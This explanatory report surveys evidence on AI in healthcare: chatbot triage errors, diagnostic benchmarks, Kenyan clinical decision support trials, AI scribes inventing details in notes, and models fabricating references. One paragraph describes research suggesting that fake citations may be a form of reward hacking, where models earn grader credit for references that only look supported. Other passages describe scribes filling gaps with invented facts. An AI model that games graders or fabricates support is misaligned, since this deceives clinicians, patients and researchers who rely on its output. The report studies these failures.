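The format changed the results for three of the models. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran 16 versions of the original asthma prompt, which asks for a letter too, and GPT-5.2 chose emergency care every time. The wording of the case must therefore matter as well as the format. Claude Opus 4.6, which made no errors on the researchers' own asthma case, chose emergency care in 7 of the 16 original prompts for asthma and 9 of the 16 for ketoacidosis.

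The replication did not include ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, where the researchers work. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the free-text answers, including their own. In the more natural format, the five models still got the urgency wrong about 30% of the time.

An OpenAI spokesperson similarly said that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model, according to Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. Medical Economics reports that OpenAI designed the product for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

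Follow-up questions may well have helped the asthma patient. But the vignettes already contained most of what a doctor would want to know, whereas the participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that error rates in real use are probably at least as high as theirs, since patients give less complete information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that in real conversations the model can also ask for missing information, so the error rates could be higher or lower. Neither study can settle this, because neither observed patients talking to ChatGPT Health.

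The exam format also does not fully excuse the asthma answers. Each answer included a short explanation in ordinary language. In the published examples of under-triage, that explanation recommended prompt medical attention but did not send the patient to an emergency department, so the patient would have received poor advice even without the letter.

Pulse's headline that ChatGPT failed to spot over half of medical emergencies therefore overstates the study's result. The study does show that in January 2026 ChatGPT Health usually advised waiting when given a complete description of a particular asthma attack. It also told many people to see a doctor when they could have stayed at home. A patient could not have told good advice from bad by the product's stated confidence, which averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones.

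*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* concludes from this study and the one by Bean and colleagues that patients should not use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. The results support that advice for diagnosis, since people without a chatbot did better. But chatbot users judged urgency about as well as people who used their usual methods, so giving up the chatbot would not by itself have improved those decisions.

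### What an 80% failure rate counts

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, April 2026) reported that models often failed more than 80% of questions about differential diagnosis. TechTarget wrote that models could not provide appropriate differential diagnoses more than 80% of the time. The study's definition of failure is much stricter than TechTarget's description suggests.

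The researchers tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference. Each case proceeded in stages, from the possible causes through the choice of tests to the final diagnosis and treatment. At each stage, the model had to select every correct answer from a list. An answer counted as a failure if it missed any correct option or included any wrong one.

Suppose a question lists ten conditions and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰), a failure rate of about 80%. A doctor might still find its list useful. The models scored between 81% and 90% overall on the study's more lenient measure of accuracy.

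The strict measure also treats serious and minor errors alike. A list fails if it leaves out a heart attack, an error that could kill a patient, but it also fails if it includes the heart attack and adds an unlikely muscle strain, which might lead to an unnecessary question.

Differential diagnosis was still the models' weakest stage. Even on the lenient measure, they were about 21 percentage points less accurate on these questions than on final diagnosis, after adjustment for other factors. Rao and colleagues attribute this to models settling on one answer too early. That is plausible, but a model can also fail these questions by including too many conditions, so the failure rate alone does not establish the cause.

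The weakness matters most for people who consult a chatbot at the start of an illness, before anyone has examined them or run tests. Dangerous conditions then need to stay among the possible diagnoses until someone can rule them out.

The study did not compare the models with doctors. It also left optional reasoning settings off, so it probably underestimated what some models could do. Medical students graded the answers, one student per answer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the family doctor Susana Manso García says this introduces some subjectivity. She also says the cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the scores too high.

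### Difficult cases where models beat doctors

Some of the strongest results for AI come from cases that doctors find hard. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a diagnostic exercise. The doctor or model starts with a short description and must ask questions and order tests to learn more before making a diagnosis. A Microsoft system built around OpenAI's o3 model diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for experienced general doctors.

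This result seriously challenges the idea that models can diagnose only from a complete summary. The system had to decide what to ask, whereas in Bean and colleagues' study the participants chose what to tell the chatbot. But another language model with access to the case record answered the questions, so the system never had to interpret what a confused or frightened patient said. The doctors also worked without the colleagues, reference books and search engines they would normally consult for a case this difficult.

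*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy...* tested seven models on 5,213 published cases of rare genetic disease. The best model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, while Exomiser, an older, established program that compares a patient's features with known diseases, did so in 35.5%.

A language model that diagnoses better than doctors may not help them much. Bean and colleagues cite research in which doctors using a model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one. The model alone beat both groups, so the doctors who had it made little use of its better answers.

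None of these studies tested models released in the second half of 2026. The most recent results, from Wu and colleagues, date mostly from May and June, when even the best system sometimes gave advice that could have caused severe harm. Newer models may do better, but higher scores on written cases would not show whether patients describe their symptoms more fully or understand the answers better.

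### A model that checks clinicians' notes in Kenya

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, a trained clinician examines the patient. While the clinician fills in the patient's record, Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs in the background and uses the language model GPT-4o to comment on the notes. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship.

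When a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the model reviews the record so far. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow one comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician has to read before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error per 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error per 14. These figures imply that without the tool, about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error.

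Penda and OpenAI staff carried out the study, and both organisations had an interest in a good result. The reviewers judged written records, so a clinician who wrote better notes could appear to make fewer errors. When GPT-4.1 judged the same visits, the reductions in errors were larger than in the doctors' reviews, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

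In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether patients benefited. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 of their patients for 14 days. Independent experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

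After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool. But the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, even a trial of this size could have missed a modest improvement.

The tool again improved the records. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But clinicians with and without the tool did not differ significantly in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure. Care may therefore have improved less than the notes did.

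The experts also examined 1,000 of the model's red alerts and rated 4.2% of them somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Six patients died during the trial and 27 went into hospital, but an independent review linked none of these events to the tool.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to open themselves, had more safety problems. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a review by doctors of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The doctors found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an unsuitable medicine or a missing diagnosis. In 67 of these visits, some of the advice ended up in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patients who had come to harm as a result. In 118 visits, the tool helped remove a risk in the clinician's original notes.

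Penda's own audit of the same early version had found no harmful advice in 99 usable cases. If the true rate was 7.8%, an audit of that size would find none less than once in a thousand times. The two groups of reviewers probably defined harm differently or looked at different kinds of advice. A hospital buying such a tool should therefore ask how the reviewers defined harm before relying on a supplier's audit.

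Some of the benefits may take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her notice a child's possible heart defect. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and prescribed medicine. Njeri says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. A trial that counted only treatment failures within 14 days might have recorded no difference for that child.

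## Invented details in clinical notes and transcripts

An AI scribe writes the clinical note and the clinician checks it, whereas in Penda Health's clinics the clinician writes the notes and a model comments on them. Tests of scribes now on sale have found notes that listed drugs nobody prescribed and examinations nobody carried out, and notes that left out allergies. Once a false entry is in a patient's record, other staff and other AI tools may treat it as fact.

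### From conversation to record

According to the American television programme Good Morning America, a phone records the conversation on a typical visit after the patient agrees. The software turns the recording into a structured note without the small talk. The note often goes into the patient's electronic record, and the doctor later reviews and signs it.

A speech recogniser turns audio into a transcript, and a language model then turns the transcript into a draft note. *For the record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that a transcript should match what people said, but a note takes judgement about what is relevant and what can safely be left out.

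Errors can arise at every step. A microphone picks up nothing when a patient nods or points to her left knee. The speech recogniser can get a drug name wrong, drop the word "not" or attribute a daughter's words to her mother, which puts the daughter's asthma in the mother's record. A camera prevents some of these errors, but in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe with a camera still got 46 of 2,160 details wrong in simulated medication histories, including a prawn allergy that it recorded as no known allergies.

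The language model can also introduce errors when the transcript is accurate. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe that attributed the cancer of a patient's maternal grandmother to the patient's mother. In another consultation, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the same scribe recorded that the clinician had given that advice. Doctors are supposed to catch such errors before signing the note, but a busy doctor reading a fluent draft will miss some.

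### Sentences invented during pauses

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of speech recognition errors, tested OpenAI's Whisper as it was in 2023, so the error rates it reports are out of date. The study used 13,140 short recordings from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 1.4% of the recordings, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said.

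The researchers found the invented text by running each recording through Whisper twice in April and May 2023 and looking for text that changed. They would have missed any invention that came out the same both times, so the true rate was probably higher. In one recording, the speaker said that someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller".

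Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19% of the transcripts with invented text, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and phrases typical of online videos, such as "Thank you for watching!", in 8%. These categories overlap, and they describe the invented text rather than harm to any patient.

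Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia (1.7%) than for the control group (1.2%). People with aphasia pause more, and on average 41% of a recording in their group contained no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suspect that during a pause the recogniser has only background noise to work from, so it relies on its predictions about likely text. Recordings with inventions were on average 29% silence or noise, only slightly more than the 26% in those without. Consultations also contain long pauses, for example while a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

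By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, it invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had previously done so. Speech recognisers from five other companies invented none on the same recordings, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But the researchers had chosen those recordings because Whisper had failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other companies.

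Later tests contradict that conclusion. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four speech recognisers from other developers produced text for 25% to 36% of audio files that contained only noise. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that a newer version of Whisper did so for 40.3% of clips without speech. The rate would be far lower in a real consultation, which is mostly speech. Developers can also reduce it. The recogniser built for *Whisper-Aware LLM*, which was trained to estimate how reliable the audio is, produced text for only 4.5% of the noise files.

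### What tests of scribes have found

Ontario's procurement agency tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. It gave every vendor the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals assessed the notes. All 20 products it approved made errors, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). Nine invented information, such as the statement "no masses found". Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

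Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, and a single hard-to-hear drug name could account for all 12 substitutions. The products may also do worse in ordinary use. Vendors generated the notes without anyone watching, so they could have run the recordings several times and sent the best result, although they signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for a presence in Ontario, so a vendor could have scored zero for accuracy and still won approval.

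Fox and colleagues made a more detailed count in the summer of 2026. They had three unnamed commercial scribes write up the same 142 consultations. Most were existing recordings or transcripts from Britain and the United States, and the researchers wrote another 40 themselves. AI models then searched the 565 notes for possible errors, and a panel of models tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The table shows the five largest groups of errors.

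| Error | Distinct errors (approximate) | Consultations affected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medicines | 47 | 33 | Ibuprofen becomes nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. |
| Invented name or sex | 49 | 34 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. |
| Missing diagnosis | 32 | 22 | The clinician suspects gastroenteritis, but the note contains only the advice. |
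| Invented date | 20 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes "August 9, 2026". |
| Invented examination | 13 | 10 | The clinician says on the phone that an examination is impossible, but the note reports one. |

The scribes had no access to patient records, which would have supplied names and dates. Excluding errors in names and dates, 24.8% of the notes had an error. The researchers graded 77% of the confirmed findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's care or safety. In one case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

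### Why the error rates differ

The share of notes found to have an error depends heavily on how strict the checker is. When Fox and colleagues rechecked about a fifth of the notes, the panel's rules flagged 27.8% of them. One of the panel's models, working alone with the same strict instructions, flagged 54.8%. Another flagged 96.5% when the researchers told it to report anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

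Two clinicians checked separate samples without knowing what the panel had decided. One agreed with 20 of the 21 errors the panel had confirmed, and the other with 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 of the panel's rejected errors that they saw to be genuine. Either the panel was too strict, or clinicians tend to agree with any error pointed out to them. Fox works at Composo, which makes tools for evaluating AI systems and so has a commercial interest in buyers taking such errors seriously.

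Strict checking also affects which errors get counted. The panel confirmed 32.2% of suspected dose or measurement errors but only 6.1% of suspected omissions, because it is easier to prove that a number is wrong than that a missing fact belonged in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in earlier audits by human reviewers.

Evidence from live patients looks more favourable. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors assessed drafts about their own patients. More than 80% of the drafts had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in this pilot found accidental omissions in 18% of 356 notes, close to the 15.4% in the Fox study. The doctors had been in the room, so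 they could notice things that no transcript contains, but they could also have forgotten what the patient said.

Some studies count sentences instead of notes, which makes the rates look much lower. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Pimenta and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from 18 experimental set-ups. Pimenta works for the scribe company Tortus. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that 44% of the fabrications could have affected diagnosis or treatment. If fabrications occurred at random, a 25-sentence note would contain at least one about 31% of the time (1 − 0.9853²⁵). They probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that figure. A vendor could still truthfully advertise an error rate of about 1% for a product that puts fabrications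 in a large share of its notes.

### What doctors gain

*Ambient AI in Primary Care*, an August 2025 survey of British GPs, included 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 80% said they spent less time on documentation, and 55% rated the scribe's notes better than standard ones. But 32% saw errors often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant to critical implications. These are users' own estimates, and doctors who had stopped using scribes would not be counted.

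*AI-Powered Notes Could Restore Face-to-Face Time in Consultations, Experts Suggest*, a local news summary, reports that appointments became 8.2% shorter and direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% in trials at nine NHS sites. That is a saving of about 50 seconds in a ten-minute appointment. Reading the draft note properly could use up much of that time, although doctors may also save time after the patient has left.

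The benefit to patients is less clear. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found no change in patient satisfaction at an American medical group. The Nuffield Trust, a British health think tank quoted in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), said that very little is understood about what the saved time makes possible.

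Doctors' own notes also contain errors, so a fair test would compare them with AI notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which a scribe vendor found fabrications in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. They also cite a larger comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, in which reviewers rated the human notes higher on every measure of quality. A doctor may still reasonably prefer a slightly worse note that leaves more time for the patient, if someone corrects the dangerous errors.

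### How a false entry spreads

In a hypothetical example, a woman with a sprained wrist tells her doctor that she takes 25 mg of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, at night. The speech recogniser transcribes this as "hydralazine", which sounds similar but is a blood-pressure drug. The language model then adds high blood pressure to her medical history, because that is the usual reason for taking hydralazine. The doctor is thinking about her wrist and signs the note without noticing the errors.

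Eight months later, she goes into hospital for an operation, and another model summarises her records: "Known high blood pressure, controlled with hydralazine." A ward doctor prescribes the drug, and her normal blood pressure falls too low.

The summary matches the note, so comparing the two would reveal neither error. Comparing the note with the transcript would reveal the invented diagnosis but not the wrong drug. To find the wrong drug, someone would have to check the original recording or the pharmacy's records, or ask the woman herself. Correcting the drug name would still leave the diagnosis in place, and the next doctor might prescribe something else for it.

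Copying text from one note to the next spreads such errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that found duplication of 54% to 78% across successive notes in hospital records. A false entry can therefore appear under several dates and signatures, as if several doctors had confirmed it.

Medical letters carry errors outside the clinic, but they also give patients a chance to notice them. Gefen (2026), in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record*, reports that a woman who had agreed to AI transcription found a false claim about drug use in one. Asylum seekers in Britain do not get this chance with the AI summaries of their interviews. Healthwatch England, which represents patients, began researching AI scribes after people told local branches that scribes were causing errors in their records. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses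 wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch found scribes had got drugs and diagnoses wrong.

Models that read patient records can pass on false medical advice as well as false facts. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, added one false recommendation to each of a set of real discharge summaries. One told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk", according to HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026). The models frequently repeated such advice. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* reports that the study covered nine models and more than a million prompts, while HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. Eyal Klang, one of the researchers, said in a statement quoted by HealthExec that how a claim was written affected the models' answers more than whether it was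 correct.

### When a case contains an invented disease

In an earlier Mount Sinai study, Omar and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional patient cases, each with one made-up test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. A model failed if it treated the made-up term as real, for example by explaining the disease or suggesting a treatment. The highest failure rate was 83%, according to Medical Economics.

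The researchers then added one line to the prompt, warning that some of the information might be inaccurate. This cut the errors "nearly in half", according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) found in *New Model, Old Risks?* that, without a cautionary prompt, GPT-5 accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt reduced GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, which suggests that the model could often avoid the error but usually did not without the warning. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and a hospital would need to repeat the test on the model its own tools use.

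It is harder to design a warning about unfamiliar terms for a scribe than for a chatbot, which can say that it does not recognise a disease's name. A scribe that leaves out every unfamiliar term could omit a new drug that the patient takes, and one that substitutes a familiar name could create the hydralazine error. It is safer to keep the term and mark it for the doctor to check. In the identity errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed, the scribes instead replaced missing information with an invented name or sex.

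## How models invent references, and how often

A chatbot asked for a source may invent a paper. When researchers tested models without web search in 2026, about 10% to 98% of the references were invented, depending on the model. Invented references have since appeared in medical journals, computer science conferences and a US government report on health. Web search makes it easier for models to find real sources, but they can still cite a real page for a claim that the page does not contain.

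### How a model puts a reference together

Suppose a student asks a model for a study of inhaler use among teenagers with asthma. The model produces likely surnames, then a title made of words common in such titles, then a journal that covers lung disease. The result might be "Patel R, Nguyen T. Inhaler technique and school absence in adolescents with asthma. Thorax 2019;74:512–518." This reference is made up, but *Thorax* is a real journal and its volume 74 appeared in 2019.

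Each part of an invented reference is plausible, but most combinations of plausible parts do not match a real paper. For example, 50 plausible lead authors, ten journals and ten years can combine in 5,000 ways. If researchers have published only 200 papers on the subject, at most 200 of those combinations (4%) are real. The problem is smaller for famous papers, because their authors, title and journal appear together so often in the training text that the model reproduces them together.

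Identifiers are especially hard to predict because a DOI or PubMed number leads to one paper, but its digits have little to do with the paper's subject. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference with the exact title of a real cardiovascular study and the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

A model can also replace correct details with likely wording, even when a search could have supplied those details. Szeider (2026) found in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search changed an author's name from "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad". It also invented page numbers when the real ones were unavailable.

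Training may make models more likely to invent references. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that developers reward answers that look well supported, and that a grader who never looks up the references gives a false one as much credit as a real one. The study sets out to test this by comparing the same models before and after that stage of training. If the explanation is right, models will sometimes invent a reference even when they could have given a real one.

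### Three ways a reference can fail

| Failure | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | The *Thorax* paper above | Search for the title in several databases and in the journal's own contents list. |
| Real source with corrupted details | The title and first author are right, but the co-authors had nothing to do with the paper. | Compare every detail with the publisher's record. |
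| Unsupported citation | A real trial that found no benefit appears as proof that the drug works. | Read the relevant part of the source, with enough knowledge to judge it. |

A failed search does not prove that a reference is false, because databases have gaps and software misreads reference lists. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a program to check 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530 that it could not match. Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month checking these by hand. They found that 1,301 were real academic works and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, which left 739 invalid references.

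A reference can be wrong even when a search finds the paper. Topaz and colleagues found that only 51.7% of references that named a real paper and gave a working identifier had the right authors. In the rest, the first author was usually correct and the model had invented the others. Someone who finds the title and recognises the first author will probably stop checking.

### GhostCite's test of 13 models

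Xu and colleagues also measured how often models invent references. They asked each of 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, for references in 40 areas of computer science. Every prompt named an area and an example paper, and asked for 10, 20 or 30 related references. The models produced 331,809 references that the researchers could check.

The checking program searched academic databases for each title and then, if necessary, the wider web. It counted a reference as invalid if it found no title more than 90% similar. The researchers checked samples by hand and found that all 400 references marked valid were real and 392 of the 400 marked invalid were false.

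About half of the references were invalid. The rate ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 50.9% for GPT-5.

These rates miss some errors because a real title with invented authors counted as valid. But the prompt probably raised the rates. It required an exact number of references and ruled out an empty answer, so a model that could produce only six real papers had to invent four more or break the instructions. Someone who asks for "a few good papers, if you know any" may get fewer false references.

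The researchers repeated the test with both web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. In nine of the 13 models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. It rose from 42.5% to 59.0% for GPT-5 and fell from 75.8% to 68.1% for Baidu's ERNIE. The number of references requested made no consistent difference either.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of the literature is fundamentally limited. Their results support this for models answering without search, but are much weaker evidence about models that use it. They switched search on through a third-party service, and they acknowledge that this may not have activated the developers' own search tools.

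### Why rates differ between studies

In the GhostCite test, the average rate of invalid references varied widely by subject. It was 28.8% for computational linguistics and 80.2% for digital libraries. The rate varied even more by date, with 27.6% of references dated 2000 invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. Many papers from 2025 appeared too late to be in the models' training text.

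Models make mistakes in references to recent papers even when search works. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. All three used their developers' own search tools. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references entirely right.

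The models were 27.7 percentage points less accurate on recent papers than on highly cited ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as evidence that the models still relied heavily on memory. Search engines may also have indexed the newest papers poorly, which would explain part of the gap.

Models do far better when they choose from papers they are given. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), eight models cited papers from a supplied list, and on average no more than 1.2% of any model's citations matched nothing on the list. The models did not have to remember or find papers, so the test did not measure whether the list was any good.

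Studies also differ in what they count as a success. Two of these studies tested DeepSeek-V3.1. In GhostCite, about 86% of the model's references had a real title. Topaz and colleagues also required a working identifier, and only 45.4% of the model's answers met that standard. Their task was also harder, because the model had to fill a particular gap in a biomedical text, while GhostCite accepted any real paper. A hospital or law firm that sees a failure rate of 14% in one report and 55% in another therefore cannot tell which product is safer without checking what each test required.

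### Results for models released in 2026

In April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, the newest of which came out in May. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 50 of the passages, the researchers had already identified the removed reference as invented. Some of those passages may have made claims that no real paper supports, which would make the task harder than usual.

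Across all 26 models, 55.4% of answers contained an invented reference, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, at 10.2%, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it gave a reference, the reference was invented 21.3% of the time. Mistral's small Ministral 3B had the highest rate, at 98.4%.

Models that find real papers equally often can differ greatly in how accurately they describe them.

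| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors correct, among those papers | Everything correct, among all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Giving a model more time to reason helps somewhat. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for 20 references related to each of 1,000 papers, again without search. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of references that matched a real publication from 78.3% to 84.8%, and reduced the share with no acceptable match from 12.4% to 6.8%. At low effort, the share that matched a real publication ranged from 53.3% to 85.6% across academic fields.

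The summaries of the model's reasoning were a poor guide to which lists to trust. Uncertainty and checking came up more often in the summaries at high effort, but within each effort level, lists with more cautious summaries were not consistently more accurate. Users still have to verify that a paper exists, even when the summary includes a reminder to do so.

None of these tests included models released in the second half of 2026. The newest models give fewer wrong answers to general factual questions, so they probably invent fewer references too, but that needs to be tested separately.

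### Invented references in published papers

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports false references in 295 of 17,842 computational linguistics papers published in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used software to extract about 740,000 references from the papers, then checked by hand those it could not match in databases. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at the last conference of that year.

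The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only references that mentioned the field's own conferences or the main preprint server. But not every false reference involves AI. The researchers also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, and authors can copy such errors from Google Scholar or reference software.

False references existed before ChatGPT. The GhostCite audit of 56,381 papers on AI and computer security found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 and in 1.61% of papers from 2025. One wrong title appeared in 16 papers, apparently because a conference website's "cite" button supplied it. The recent rise is consistent with the spread of AI writing tools, but a false reference does not prove that a paper's authors used such a tool.

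NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has the same problem, although its authors and reviewers are experts in the technology. The AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and identified 100 invented references in 53 of them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted these by their most obvious fault:

| Most obvious fault | References |
|---|---|
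| Entirely invented | 66 |
| Mixture of real and false details | 27 |
| Identifier that leads to a different paper | 4 |
| Unfilled placeholder, such as "Firstname Lastname" | 2 |
| Plausible title that does not exist | 1 |

Ansari did the sorting alone, and several categories overlap. One of the invented references also appeared in an earlier preprint. Ansari suggests that a model learned it from that preprint during training, but the NeurIPS authors could equally have copied it themselves.

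Three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers, but reviewers usually assume that authors have read what they cite. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 39 of 94 researchers admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

The largest audit, of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them, according to the University of Eastern Finland, one of whose researchers took part. That is only about one reference in 24,000, but some of the invented references have already spread to systematic reviews, which inform clinical care. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

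Invented references are quickly becoming more common. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the audit found them in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without a PubMed number and did not estimate how many false ones it missed. The audit also could not distinguish careless use of AI from deliberate fraud.

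Official reports have also contained false references. Ansari mentions the corrections to the Make America Healthy Again report, which a US presidential commission published in May 2025. Journalists found that several of the studies it cited did not exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, which cannot explain citations to nonexistent studies, and the government issued a corrected version.

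### The chance that a list contains a false reference

Even a low error rate makes a long reference list risky. Suppose each of 20 references has a 5% chance of being invented, and that each is independent of the others. The chance that all 20 are real is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. The chance that at least one is invented is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

In practice, if one reference in a list is invented, others are more likely to be, because they usually come from the same model and concern the same subject. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented. In an extreme case, one list in 20 could be entirely invented and the other 19 entirely real. The average error rate would still be 5%, but only 5% of lists would contain an invented reference.

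The chance that a list of 20 references contains at least one invented reference is probably between 5% and 64%. Clustering makes a list with no invented references more likely, but it also means that anyone who finds one should check all the others.

### Whether cited pages support medical claims

All of these counts concern whether a source exists. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, examined whether sources support what models say about health. Their automated system, SourceCheckup, compared 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources from seven models' answers to 800 common medical questions. Doctors independently checked the system's judgements, and their assessments supported its findings.

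Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that the cited sources did not fully support. Some sources contradicted the answer. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. The models are now old, but the result shows why a working link is weak evidence for a medical claim.

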